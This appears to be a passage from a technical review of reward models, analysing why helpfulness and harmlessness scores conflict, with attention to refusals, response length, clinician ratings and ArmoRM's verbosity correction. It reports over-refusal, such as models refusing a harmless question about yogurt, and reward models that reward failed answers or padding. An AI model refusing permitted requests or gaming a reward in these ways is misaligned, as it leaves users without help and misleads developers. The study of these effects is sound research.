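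The correlation of 0.60 between two models trained on similar data for the same purpose is only moderate, yet the helpfulness and harmlessness models from Lee and colleagues had a negative correlation at least as strong (−0.65). Two noisy sets of scores for separate attributes would not normally be so closely related. A feature that raises one score and lowers the other could produce such a correlation, and refusal is an obvious candidate.

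### Labels or learned scorers

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) provide evidence of this kind of opposition in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They trained six small language models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families on HH-RLHF's helpfulness comparisons, its harmlessness comparisons or both, with three random seeds for each combination, which produced 54 reward models.

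One of their tests, XSTest, contains unsafe questions that a model should refuse and safe questions that only look unsafe. The accuracy figures they report can be used to calculate how often each type of reward model preferred a refusal.

| Training data | Prefers refusal, unsafe questions | Prefers refusal, safe questions | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 94.2% | 4.4 |
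| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 8.6% | 2.9 |
| Both | 86.1% | 36.1% | 50.0 |

The harmlessness models almost always preferred the refusal, and the helpfulness models almost always preferred the answer. Whether the question was safe made little difference to either type. If a language model refuses some requests and answers others, the scores from two such reward models will have a strong negative correlation. Lee and colleagues used reward models trained on the same two halves of HH-RLHF and based on the same family of small models.

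Tanwar and Atanasova emphasise the loss of accuracy from joint training. Averaged over eight safety tests, the models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were right about 61% of the time, compared with 71% for the harmlessness models. On 17 helpfulness tests, the difference was negligible (50% against 51% for the helpfulness models). But a model that always prefers refusals would do well on the safety average, because a refusal is the right answer in most of those tests. On XSTest, only the jointly trained models could tell safe questions from unsafe ones.

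The researchers also looked for the conflict inside the networks by identifying the neurons most active on each kind of data. The helpfulness and harmlessness models shared about 50% of these neurons, compared with 30% for random selections. Switching off the shared neurons in the jointly trained models lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points on safety tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons specific to one attribute lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

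They also copied the shared neurons' activity from either the helpfulness model or the harmlessness model into the jointly trained one. On safety tasks, the two sources tended to change the jointly trained model's accuracy in opposite directions. On helpfulness tasks the effect was close to zero, so the evidence for a conflict within the shared neurons comes mainly from the safety tasks.

The strong negative correlation in these results is between the scores of the trained reward models. Each model learned from a different kind of conversation, and their scores conflict when researchers apply both models to the same response. Contradictory labels on the same pair cannot be the cause, because no pair in HH-RLHF has both a helpfulness and a harmlessness label.

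The labels probably still contributed to the rule. Chehbouni and colleagues found that many responses labelled more harmless in HH-RLHF were failed answers, and a reward model trained on these labels may learn to reward failed answers. Yang and colleagues' model behaved as if this had happened. When asked how to get a bank job under a fake identity, it gave ordinary job-application advice if the weights were equal, but replied that it did not understand the question if all the weight was on harmlessness.

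Lee and colleagues found a similar fault when they trained models with the harmlessness scorer. With a high weight on harmlessness, the models refused harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The scorer rewarded these refusals, but a second harmlessness scorer, not used in training, penalised them. When the researchers rescored the HH-RLHF responses with new scorers for both attributes, they found that putting more weight on harmlessness eventually lowered both scores. The apparent trade-off on these responses therefore depended on which harmlessness scorer was used.

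A reward model can judge both helpfulness and safety well. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 scorers on pairs of responses to real users' prompts, using GPT-4's ratings as the standard. Starling-RM-34B, a reward model that gives a single score, chose the better response in 77.4% of helpfulness pairs and 79.5% of harmlessness pairs. Across all 19 scorers, the two accuracies correlate at about +0.70. The pairs come from separate sets of prompts, so the correlation is between scorers' skills at the two tasks, not between the helpfulness and safety of a response. The correlation does mean that learning to recognise safe responses need not make a scorer worse at recognising helpful ones.

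## How length, style and refusals affect helpfulness and safety ratings

In Tanwar and Atanasova's tests, harmlessness reward models almost always scored refusals above answers, and helpfulness reward models almost always did the reverse. Human raters may also respond to refusals and to a response's length, layout and tone. Some of these features weaken the correlation between helpfulness and safety ratings, and others strengthen it.

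### How one feature can change both ratings

A feature that affects both the helpfulness and safety ratings contributes a positive correlation between them if it moves them in the same direction, and a negative one otherwise.

| Feature of the response | Likely effect on helpfulness rating | Likely effect on safety rating | Contribution to the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable detail for a harmful purpose | Higher | Lower | Negative |
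| Refusal of a harmful request | Lower | Higher | Negative |
| Nonsense in reply to a harmful request | Lower | Higher | Negative |
| Refusal of a harmless request | Lower | Little change | Near zero |
| Sound advice and relevant warnings | Higher | Higher | Positive |
| Clear layout or a confident tone | Higher | Higher, through a halo effect | Positive |

Length doesn't have its own row because it is associated with nearly all of these features. Refusals tend to be short, while sound advice and instructions for a crime can both be long.

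The contributions can cancel out. Suppose that several features vary independently of one another and have straight-line effects. If feature *k* correlates at *a*<sub>k</sub> with helpfulness and at *b*<sub>k</sub> with safety, the correlation between the two ratings is

$$r_{hs} = \sum_k a_k b_k + e$$

where *e* is the part that the features do not explain. In an invented dataset, refusal correlates at −0.5 with helpfulness and +0.4 with safety, which contributes −0.20. Clear layout correlates at +0.3 with both and contributes +0.09. Sound advice correlates at +0.4 and +0.3 and contributes +0.12. If *e* is zero, the total is +0.01, and the ratings look independent even though all three features affect both of them. With more dangerous requests in the data, refusals would probably matter more and the total could turn negative.

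Some of these features are also easier for developers to fix than others. The details that make instructions for a crime useful are often the ones that make them dangerous, so the conflict between helpfulness and safety is hard to avoid there. Nonsense answers also create a negative correlation between the two ratings, but a better model would not produce them.

### Opposite length effects in HH-RLHF

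Length and preference are related in opposite ways in the helpfulness and harmlessness halves of HH-RLHF. Chehbouni and colleagues report average response lengths for the helpfulness comparisons and the full training set, and the harmlessness figures can be calculated from these by subtraction.

| Comparisons | Number of pairs | Preferred response, tokens | Rejected response, tokens | Difference |
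|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 118,263 | 84.7 | 76.5 | +8.2 |
| Harmlessness | 42,537 | 39.3 | 50.4 | −11.1 |
| All | 160,800 | 72.7 | 69.6 | +3.1 |

Preferred responses were on average 11% longer than rejected ones when crowdworkers judged helpfulness, and 22% shorter when they judged harmlessness. The test set shows the same pattern for harmlessness, with preferred responses averaging 41 tokens and rejected ones 51.

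The helpfulness result is typical of preference data. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) finds that preferred responses are generally longer across 14 widely used datasets, but it does not separate safety judgements from other preferences.

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, pooled the two halves of HH-RLHF and found that preferred responses were only 2.87 words longer on average. They describe this as a modest bias towards length, but the small average is mostly the result of a larger positive difference in one half and a larger negative difference in the other partly cancelling out.

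Oprea and Bâra also found nearly identical refusal rates, 72–73%, among preferred and rejected responses, and concluded that refusal does little to distinguish them. Their average text is about 950 characters long, far longer than a 73-token reply, so they probably measured whole conversations. The two conversations in a pair are identical up to the final reply, so if the refusal count also covered the shared part, the rates would be similar regardless of what crowdworkers thought of refusals.

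Chehbouni and colleagues found far more failed answers than sensible refusals among the shorter responses in the harmlessness half. Failures such as repeating the question are short, so part of the link between brevity and harmlessness probably comes from weak models failing to answer.

BeaverTails may have less of this problem. Chehbouni and colleagues trained a classifier on their own HH-RLHF annotations and applied it to the BeaverTails conversations labelled harmless. It marked 19% of them as failed answers, compared with 44.5% in the hand-labelled HH-RLHF sample. The 19% is approximate because the classifier was trained only on HH-RLHF and was 79% accurate on failed answers there.

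### What reward models learn about length

Reward models learn the same opposite effects. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained helpfulness reward models on three datasets and measured how strongly the scores correlated with response length. The datasets were WebGPT; Stack, which relies on votes on technical answers; and RLCD, which takes prompts from HH-RLHF but instructs a model to write the better and worse responses.

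The researchers then balanced the training data so that the preferred response was longer as often as it was shorter, and by similar amounts.

| Training data | Correlation with length | Correlation after balancing | Accuracy | Accuracy after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 | −0.13 | 61.5% | 52.6% |
| Stack | 0.55 | −0.09 | 70.0% | 61.9% |
| RLCD | 0.67 | 0.62 | 80.0% | 73.1% |

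On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation but left accuracy close to the 50% expected from guessing. The original model had apparently learned little about the answers beyond their length. Balancing probably also reduced the amount of training data, which could explain part of the drop in accuracy.

Singhal and colleagues found that scores from a harmlessness reward model trained on HH-RLHF had a correlation of about −0.3 with response length. Training a language model on these scores did not make its responses longer, whereas training on helpfulness scores did. The researchers suggest that short responses, such as declining to answer, are often harmless. The harmlessness-trained model's responses eventually "started to look strange", which suggests that the reward model also rewarded superficial features.

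To test the effect of length directly, they also trained a language model with a reward based only on how close each response came to a target length. AI judges then compared its responses with those of the starting model. On WebGPT, the length-trained model won 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for a model trained on the learned helpfulness reward. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%.

The longest of eight responses from the starting model won only 48% of WebGPT comparisons, even though these responses were longer than the length-trained model's (141 tokens against 118). This suggests the judges were not responding to length alone. Training for length must have changed the content too, perhaps by making the answers more descriptive.

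### Can length explain the conflict?

If helpfulness scores rise with length and harmlessness scores fall with it, length alone will make the two scores correlate negatively. If length's correlation is +0.67 with helpfulness (the RLCD figure) and −0.3 with harmlessness, the resulting correlation between the scores would be 0.67 × −0.3 = −0.20. Lee and colleagues found a much stronger negative correlation for HH-RLHF responses, about −0.67 when converted to Pearson's correlation.

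Putting these three figures into the formula for a partial correlation gives

$$r_{hs \cdot l} = \frac{-0.67 - (0.67)(-0.3)}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.67^2)(1 - 0.3^2)}} \approx -0.66$$

Holding length fixed would barely change the correlation, because it removes variation from each score as well as some of the variation they share. The figures come from different reward models and different responses, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that length is not the main reason for the conflict between these scores. Refusal could still be the main reason, because a refusal and an answer can have the same length.

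Length could matter more for human labels, because their conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is much weaker. In PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, tau is −0.08, and a moderate length effect could account for all of it. For example, the longer response might be the more helpful one in 64% of pairs and the less harmful one in 36%. If each judgement counts as +1 when it favours the longer response and −1 when it favours the shorter one, the averages are +0.28 for helpfulness and −0.28 for harmlessness. Their product is −0.08, the same as the observed tau.

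Length could also make the conflict between helpfulness and safety look weaker than it is. This would happen if longer responses tended to win on both attributes, as the BeaverTails instructions encourage for safe answers.

PKU-SafeRLHF could be used to settle the question because it labels every pair for both helpfulness and safety. An analyst could first exclude pairs that contain a refusal, then compare only responses of similar length. If the conflict between the two labels disappeared after the first step, refusals would be its main cause. If it disappeared only after the second, the amount of detail would be the more likely cause. Neither Singhal and colleagues nor Chehbouni and colleagues ran this test.

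*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports that longer responses received slightly higher harmfulness scores, with a correlation of 0.208 for responses of 6 to 95 words. The correlation was also positive among refusals alone. A longer refusal has more room for a harmful remark, and a response that declines at first may go on to give part of the answer.

The cost model in Vu and colleagues' examples showed the opposite tendency, scoring an explained refusal above a bare one. The two results are compatible if one judge checked for policy violations and the other had learned to reward guidance. A longer refusal can therefore be rated more or less safe than a shorter one, depending on how the judge defines safety.

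### What clinicians rewarded in medical answers

*Preferred, Not Safer* covers a setting where safety depends more on accurate advice than on declining dangerous requests. At least 736 clinicians from more than 28 countries compared answers from 13 language models without knowing which model had written them. They made 26,804 choices across 76 specialties and scored answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness. A score of −1 or lower meant a clinically meaningful failure.

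The researchers had enough data on 5,168 comparisons to examine what predicted the clinicians' choices. They divided the features into three groups and fitted a logistic regression to each group, using the differences between the two answers. Escalation means advising the person to seek urgent or professional care.

| Features used | Pseudo-*R*² | Reported share | Typical probability given to the clinician's choice |
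|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and harmlessness scores | 0.551 | 48.3% | 73% |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 51.6% | 75% |
| Refusal and escalation | 0.0002 | 0.1% | 50% |
| All of them | 0.731 | | 83% |

McFadden's pseudo-*R*² measures how much better a model predicts choices than a baseline that ignores the features. Let ℓ be the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the choices clinicians actually made, and let ℓ<sub>0</sub> be the same sum for the baseline. Then

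$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\ell}{\ell_0}$$

The researchers entered every comparison in both orders, so the baseline gives each answer a 50% chance. A pseudo-*R*² of 0 means the model does no better than a coin toss, and 1 means it predicts every choice with certainty, but values in between are not shares of variance. With a 50% baseline, the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to the actual choices is 2<sup>−(1−*R*²)</sup>, the formula used for the last column of the table.

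The reported shares of 48.3% and 51.6% can be misleading because the feature groups overlap. Each share is a group's pseudo-*R*² divided by the sum for all three groups, which is 1.14, but the model with all the features reaches only 0.731. Adding length, clarity and completeness to the two safety scores raises the pseudo-*R*² by 0.18. Adding the safety scores and the refusal features to length, clarity and completeness raises it by 0.14. Either group can account for the remaining 0.41 on its own. In most cases, then, the answer that looked better was also the one clinicians scored as safer or more accurate.

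*Preferred, Not Safer* calls length, clarity and completeness surface features, but only length can be measured directly from the text. Clinicians scored clarity and completeness, and those scores partly reflect safety. An answer about a drug is incomplete if it leaves out a dangerous interaction, and an unclear dose can lead to an overdose. The scores may also reflect a halo effect, since the same clinician chose the better answer and scored it. The paper's 51.6% figure covers all three features together, so it doesn't estimate the effect of length or style alone.

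The surface group had the larger share in all six specialty groups that the researchers analysed separately, from 54.1% in internal medicine to 66.4% in urology. The overlap between the surface group and the other group affects these shares too.

Refusals made up only about 1.5% to 5% of answers, which limits how much they could explain, but their rarity does not fully account for the tiny pseudo-*R*². If 1.5% of answers were refusals, about 3% of comparisons would pair a refusal with a non-refusal. If clinicians had always rejected the refusal, the pseudo-*R*² would be about 0.03, which is 150 times the reported value. Either clinicians had no strong view on refusals, or the text rules used to detect them were often wrong. Such rules could easily misclassify an answer that begins "I cannot give a diagnosis" and then offers useful advice.

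### Why longer medical answers look less safe

Clinicians tended to prefer longer answers, but longer answers failed more often. About 49.7% of long answers failed on harmlessness, compared with 22.6% of short ones. On accuracy, 49.6% of long answers failed, compared with 24.1% of short ones.

But they compare answers to different questions. Harmlessness failures were also more common for long questions (36.9%) than for short ones (22.0%), and a complicated case probably leads to both a longer answer and more mistakes. Within a comparison, both answers address the same case. The preferred answer tended to be longer but seldom scored as less safe, so length cannot have been strongly tied to lower safety scores within most comparisons.

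Length may make errors harder to notice. Among short answers, the models that clinicians preferred also tended to be more accurate (Spearman correlation 0.62), but among long answers there was almost no correlation (0.01). The correlation between preference and harmlessness was also lower for long answers, at −0.14 compared with 0.25 for short ones. These figures compare at most 13 models that did not all answer the same questions, so the differences could be due to chance or to the mix of cases.

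### Refusals and caution in ordinary conversation

Most chatbot requests are neither medical nor dangerous. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied such requests using PRISM, a public dataset of conversations from late 2023. Participants sent an opening message, received replies from up to four of 21 models and rated each reply from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues removed very short replies from the 30,049 rated first replies and analysed the remaining 29,347, which came from conversations with 1,396 people.

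They measured twelve features of each text and estimated how each related to the rating, holding constant the other features, the prompt, the model and the position on the screen. The table shows six of the results. One unit is a standard deviation of the differences between replies in the same conversation.

| Feature | Change in rating per unit |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
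| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Words of caution | +0.05 |
| Refusal or AI-disclaimer language | −2.14 |

People gave lower ratings to replies with refusals or disclaimers, but not to replies with cautious language. The caution measure counted phrases such as "consult a" and "it is important to note" and words such as "risk", so warnings apparently didn't lower ratings. The refusal measure also counted phrases such as "as an AI", so some of the drop in ratings may reflect irritation with disclaimers in replies that did answer the question.

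When participants later compared two replies from the same model, they still rated longer replies higher (+1.84) and replies with refusal language lower (−0.81), so differences between models cannot be the only explanation. The penalty for refusal language was 1.18 points smaller in conversations about controversial topics, where people may have seen more reason for a chatbot to hold back.

The typical reply was only 57 words long, and extra detail probably helps a short reply more than an already detailed one, as the HelpSteer ratings also suggested. In their written comments, 24% of participants asked for longer or more detailed replies at least once, and 7% asked for shorter ones. Only 3% complained about refusals or evasion. Chen and colleagues' coding rules missed most requests about length, so the true percentages for those requests are probably higher.

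### What made a reply seem safe or helpful

After each conversation, participants rated their preferred first reply on seven attributes, including safety and helpfulness. Chen and colleagues related these ratings to textual differences between the preferred reply and the others, and separately to the preferred reply's own textual features. All coefficients are in standard deviations.

| Perceived attribute | Feature | Compared with other replies | Reply's own features |
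|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Coherence (the strongest predictor) | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Safety | Words of caution | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Helpfulness | Relevance to the prompt | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Helpfulness | Refusal or disclaimer language | −0.05 | −0.12 |

Lists and headings predicted helpfulness most strongly in the comparison with other replies (0.07), while refusal language was the strongest predictor in the analysis of the reply's own features.

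Coherence was the strongest predictor of perceived safety, so no other feature's association with perceived safety can have exceeded 0.04 or 0.05 in either direction. Refusal language went with lower helpfulness ratings and, given this limit, with little or no gain in perceived safety. This fits the first table's row for refusals of harmless requests, since refusing a harmless request prevents no harm.

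Two limitations of the data would weaken the measured associations. Participants rated only the reply they had liked best, so most unpopular refusals never received a safety or helpfulness rating. Safety ratings also averaged 85 out of 100, which left little room for any feature to raise them.

Participants who said safety mattered more to them did not clearly give more weight to words of caution. The estimated increase was 0.20 rating points, with a standard error of 0.17. Chen and colleagues suggest that their text measures often failed to capture what people meant when they named an attribute. For instance, a person who values safety may want accurate advice rather than more warnings.

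### Do people rate safety and helpfulness together?

Across the 21 models, the average ratings for the seven attributes had a mean correlation of 0.92. People usually found the more helpful models safer, more factual and more fluent too. These averages show no trade-off between helpfulness and safety, but they are a poor guide to how the ratings relate among replies from one model.

The 0.92 does not mean that participants gave every attribute the same rating. They also scored how much each attribute had mattered to their choice. Each score was much more closely related to the rating of the same attribute (coefficients of 0.20 to 0.58) than to the ratings of the other six (averages of 0.00 to 0.07). Similar wording in the two sets of questions could explain part of this difference, but a halo effect alone would not produce it.

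PRISM could also provide a correlation between safety and helpfulness for individual replies, but it would cover only preferred replies, which could distort it. People may choose a reply because it is very helpful or because it is very safe, so replies that are weak on both would be missing. Their absence alone can make the two attributes look more opposed than they are in the full set of replies.

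### Confident wording

Tone can also change ratings. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, an older experiment by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, examined whether assertiveness and complexity influence human judgements. Chen and colleagues cite its finding that people judge assertive responses to be more factual than they are. Neither Chen and colleagues nor *Preferred, Not Safer* measured assertiveness, so their results do not replicate the experiment.

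If a confident tone makes a wrong answer seem right, it can raise both correctness and helpfulness ratings. In medicine it could raise safety ratings too, because a clinician who misses an error will also miss the harm it could cause. Some of the agreement between preference and safety scores in the clinical data may therefore come from answers that were merely convincing. To measure this effect, researchers would need to have clinicians rate confident and hesitant versions of the same advice, with the same errors in both.

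## Reward models that score several attributes and weight them by prompt

Training an assistant usually requires a single reward, so a developer with separate scores for helpfulness, safety and verbosity has to combine them. Fixed weights would count safety equally for a request for a poison recipe and a request for a birthday poem. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, by Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024; a different team from the one behind HelpSteer), introduces ArmoRM, a model with 19 reward heads and a gating network that uses the prompt to set the weight of each head. The team found that most heads correlated strongly with verbosity, and tried to remove that influence before combining the scores.

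### Nineteen heads on a frozen model

ArmoRM starts from a version of Llama-3 8B that a team including four of ArmoRM's five developers had already trained as a Bradley-Terry reward model. Wang, Xiong and colleagues removed the layer that produced its single score and froze everything else. For each prompt and response, the frozen part (the backbone) outputs a long list of numbers, called features (*f*). Each head scores one attribute by computing a weighted sum of those features, *r*<sub>i</sub> = *w*<sub>i</sub> · *f*. The developers found the weights *w*<sub>i</sub> by linear regression on the ratings in eight datasets.

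| Dataset | Examples | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | Overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| BeaverTails-30k | 30,000 | Safe or unsafe |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | Code complexity, style, explanation, instruction following, readability |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | One overall score |
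| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | Overall quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | One score from an AI judge |
| Argilla-Math-Preference | 2,400 | Adds to UltraFeedback's instruction following |

The developers rescaled all ratings to a range of 0 to 1. They kept similar attributes separate, so ArmoRM has one head for helpfulness ratings from HelpSteer's contractors and another for helpfulness ratings from GPT-4 in UltraFeedback.

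Only one of the 19 heads scores safety. Its training labels come from BeaverTails and are either 1 for safe or 0 for unsafe, so they don't measure degrees of harm. All of its training examples are answers to red-team questions, so its scores for a cooking question or a piece of code are extrapolations.

### Why heads can correlate without shared labels

Each example has ratings from only one dataset, and the developers left the missing ratings out of the calculation. Because the backbone is frozen, this amounts to 19 separate regressions. The five HelpSteer heads are trained on the same responses, so their scores can reproduce the correlations in its annotators' ratings. The safety head and the HelpSteer helpfulness head have no examples in common, so no rater's labels determine how their scores should relate.

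Their scores can still correlate, because both heads use the same features. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the features across a set of responses, then

$$\text{Cov}(r_i, r_j) = w_i^\top \Sigma\, w_j$$

Suppose the safety head depends only on a feature that indicates refusal, and the helpfulness head only on a feature that indicates usable detail. The heads share no features, so their weight vectors are orthogonal. If refusal and detail correlate at −0.6 in a set of responses, the head scores also correlate at −0.6. In another set, where no response refuses, the correlation could be zero or positive, because Σ changes with the responses.

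The backbone's earlier training probably makes the heads' scores more correlated. The backbone was trained to distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones, so some of its features likely indicate general quality, and many heads would use them.

Regression also removes noise that weakens correlations between human ratings, so a head's predictions can track verbosity more closely than the ratings it learned from do. The correlation between helpfulness and verbosity ratings in HelpSteer was 0.26. If the features predict half of the variance in each rating and the rest is unrelated noise, the correlation between the two heads' predictions would be 0.26 / 0.5 = 0.52.

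Neither the ArmoRM paper nor its model card gives correlations between heads. A forum post, *Do reward models encode what their labels claim*, reports an average absolute Spearman correlation of 0.454 across 1,600 pooled responses from HH-RLHF, with 25 of the 171 pairs of heads above 0.7. The weight vectors were nearly at right angles, which would fit the explanation above. But the post is weak evidence, because LessWrong rejected it under its rule against AI-written work and some of the head names it uses do not exist in ArmoRM, which makes its figures for particular attributes unusable.

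### From nineteen scores to one reward

The gating network takes the backbone's features for the prompt alone and passes them through three hidden layers. A softmax function then turns the 19 outputs *z*<sub>i</sub> into weights that are never negative and always add up to one:

$$g_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The reward is the weighted sum of the head scores, after the correction for verbosity. Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained the gating network on ten preference datasets, including HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, while keeping the backbone and the heads fixed. They used the Bradley-Terry formula but multiplied the difference between two rewards by a learned scale, starting at 100. Averages of scores between 0 and 1 differ little between responses, but at a scale of 100, a gap of 0.02 gives the higher-scoring response an 88% chance of being preferred.

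Because the weights cannot be negative, the network cannot subtract verbosity. If every head's score rises with verbosity, so does every weighted average of the scores. Wang, Xiong and colleagues therefore had to correct the heads before combining them. HelpSteer2, by contrast, could give its verbosity head a weight of −0.4.

### How the verbosity correction works

The correction subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score *v* from each head:

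$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i v$$

The developers chose each λ<sub>i</sub> so that the corrected head has no correlation with the verbosity head on UltraFeedback responses. For Pearson's correlation, the right value follows in one step, because a correlation is zero when the covariance is zero:

$$\text{Cov}(r_i - \lambda_i v,\ v) = \text{Cov}(r_i, v) - \lambda_i \text{Var}(v) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda_i = \frac{\text{Cov}(r_i, v)}{\text{Var}(v)}$$

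This λ is the slope of a regression of the head's score on verbosity. The correlation between two heads' corrected scores therefore equals the partial correlation between their original scores with verbosity held fixed, but only on the data used to set the slopes.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues used Spearman's correlation, which has no such formula. But raising λ can only move longer responses down the ranking relative to shorter ones, so the correlation falls steadily and a simple search finds the value of λ at which it reaches zero.

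An invented example with three heads shows the Pearson version in full. Four reference responses have the following scores.

| Reference response | Verbosity | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The squared deviations of verbosity from its average sum to 0.20. The products of the verbosity and helpfulness deviations sum to 0.12, and those for verbosity and safety sum to 0.02. So λ is 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.1 for safety.

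The reward model now scores two responses to a dangerous request. Applying the correction to the verbosity head gives λ = 1 and a corrected score of zero, so the reward in the table excludes that head.

| | Short refusal | Detailed harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Helpfulness | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Safety | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Corrected helpfulness | 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.7 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.28 |
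| Corrected safety | 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.88 | 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.23 |
| Reward with weights 0.3 (helpfulness) and 0.7 (safety) | 0.670 | 0.245 |
| Reward with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.250 | 0.275 |

The refusal wins easily when most of the weight is on safety, but the harmful answer wins narrowly when the weights suit an ordinary question. With those weights and no correction, the harmful answer would have won by a wide margin (0.66 against 0.36), because the correction attributes three quarters of its lead in helpfulness to length.

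### The penalties in the released model

The actual values of λ are in a matrix that comes with the public model. Neither the paper nor the model card, *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model* by Wang, Xiong and colleagues, lists them.

The card gives one indirect clue by listing the three largest coefficients in the final reward, after the correction, for a prompt asking for synonyms of "beautiful".

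| Head | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Code complexity | +0.199 |
| HelpSteer verbosity | −0.109 |
| UltraFeedback instruction following | +0.079 |

Collecting all the terms that contain *v* shows where the negative number comes from. The coefficient on verbosity is

$$g_v - \sum_i g_i \lambda_i$$

where *g*<sub>v</sub> is the gating weight of the verbosity head. If λ is 1 for that head, its own terms cancel, and the other heads' penalties, weighted by the gating network, add up to 0.109. On this prompt, then, the typical penalty was probably around a tenth of a point per point of verbosity, much smaller than the 0.6 in the invented example.

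λ can be small even when the correlation is strong, because λ is a slope: the correlation times the head's standard deviation, divided by verbosity's. If the standard deviation of verbosity scores is five times that of a head's scores, a correlation of 0.55 gives a λ of 0.11. The card's example is therefore consistent with the finding that most heads correlate strongly with verbosity, but cannot confirm it.

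### Where the correction can fail

The correction guarantees zero correlation with verbosity only on UltraFeedback, which deliberately contains no safety conversations. On other data, the slope of a head's corrected score against verbosity is its uncorrected slope on that data minus the λ from UltraFeedback. In the invented example, safety rose slightly with verbosity, so λ was +0.1. On dangerous requests, where the safe responses are often short refusals, safety might fall by 0.4 for each point of verbosity before the correction and would then fall by 0.5 after it. The correction is meant to make the reward neutral about length, but here it would increase the advantage that short refusals already have.

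The slope among answers to the same prompt can also differ from the slope across all answers. Wang, Xiong and colleagues do not say that they separated prompts when they set λ, and some prompts call for long answers. Suppose that helpfulness rises by 0.9 per point of verbosity among answers to the same prompt and by 0.3 between prompts, with half of the variance in verbosity at each level. The pooled slope is then 0.6. Subtracting it leaves a slope of 0.3 among answers to the same prompt, which are the only ones a reward model needs to compare, so padding an answer would still raise its reward.

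The correction also removes some information worth keeping. HelpSteer's annotators counted completeness as part of correctness, so a response can be long because it contains everything the user needs. Using one λ per head does not separate that response from one that repeats itself. It also applies the same penalty whether the prompt asks for a one-word answer or a detailed guide.

A further problem is that an assistant trained on the reward will produce responses unlike those in UltraFeedback. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested ODIN, an earlier method that learns separate rewards for quality and length, and judged the results with a larger "gold" reward model not used in training. Choosing the best of several responses with ODIN raised the gold score modestly, but reinforcement learning with ODIN lowered it. ODIN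 differs from ArmoRM's correction, so this evidence is indirect, but it suggests that controlling length leaves other ways to earn an undeserved reward.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues did not publish a comparison of ArmoRM with and without the correction, so the correction's effect on the model's accuracy is unknown.

### What the gating weights reveal

Wang, Xiong and colleagues argue for a gating network partly because the safety head should have a large weight on prompts that could easily lead to unsafe responses, but matters less for mathematics problems. Neither their paper nor the model card reports the average safety weight on harmful and ordinary prompts, so readers can't tell from them whether the trained network behaves this way. These averages would be easy to measure because the model is public and the gating weights depend only on the prompt.

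The conference version of the paper does include a test of the network as a whole. Wang, Xiong and colleagues also trained a set of weights that stay the same for every prompt, and compared them with the network's prompt-dependent weights on RewardBench. Both versions used the verbosity correction.

| RewardBench category | Fixed weights | Gating network | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4% | 96.9% | −2.5 |
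| Chat-Hard | 62.3% | 76.8% | +14.5 |
| Safety | 90.2% | 92.2% | +2.0 |
| Reasoning | 92.5% | 97.3% | +4.8 |
| Overall | 84.9% | 89.0% | +4.1 |

The Chat-Hard score gained more than 14 points, while the Safety score gained two, partly because it had little room to rise. Safety should have gained the most if the main benefit came from giving safety more weight on dangerous prompts.

A gating weight sets how much one attribute counts toward the reward, but it is also easy to misread as a measure of how two attributes relate. The weights are the same for every response to a prompt, whereas a correlation describes how scores vary between responses. Two heads with a strong negative correlation can both have high weights. In the invented example, the two rows of rewards used different weights on the same head scores, and the conflict between helpfulness and safety was equally large in both.

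The weights also don't necessarily show which attributes matter. If two heads always gave the same score, any division of weight between them would produce the same reward, so the training data could not determine the split. A head whose scores barely change between responses has little effect even with a high weight. In the model card's example, code complexity has the largest coefficient on a vocabulary question, probably because that head's score reflects some feature of good short answers.

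URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, a later model on Hugging Face, has a gating layer inspired by ArmoRM's, but its heads cover only the HelpSteer2 attributes, so the layer has no safety score to give more weight.

*Pragma-VL* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds prompt-dependent weights into the training labels for models that handle images as well as text. GPT-4o rated each response for helpfulness and harmlessness from −2 to 2. It also chose one of five pairs of weights for the query, such as 1.0 and 0.0 when helpfulness was the main concern, or 0.5 and 0.5 for a neutral query. The researchers repeated this five times per response, then moved the weights towards whichever attribute had the more consistent ratings, so the final weights reflect GPT-4o's uncertainty as well as the query's risk.

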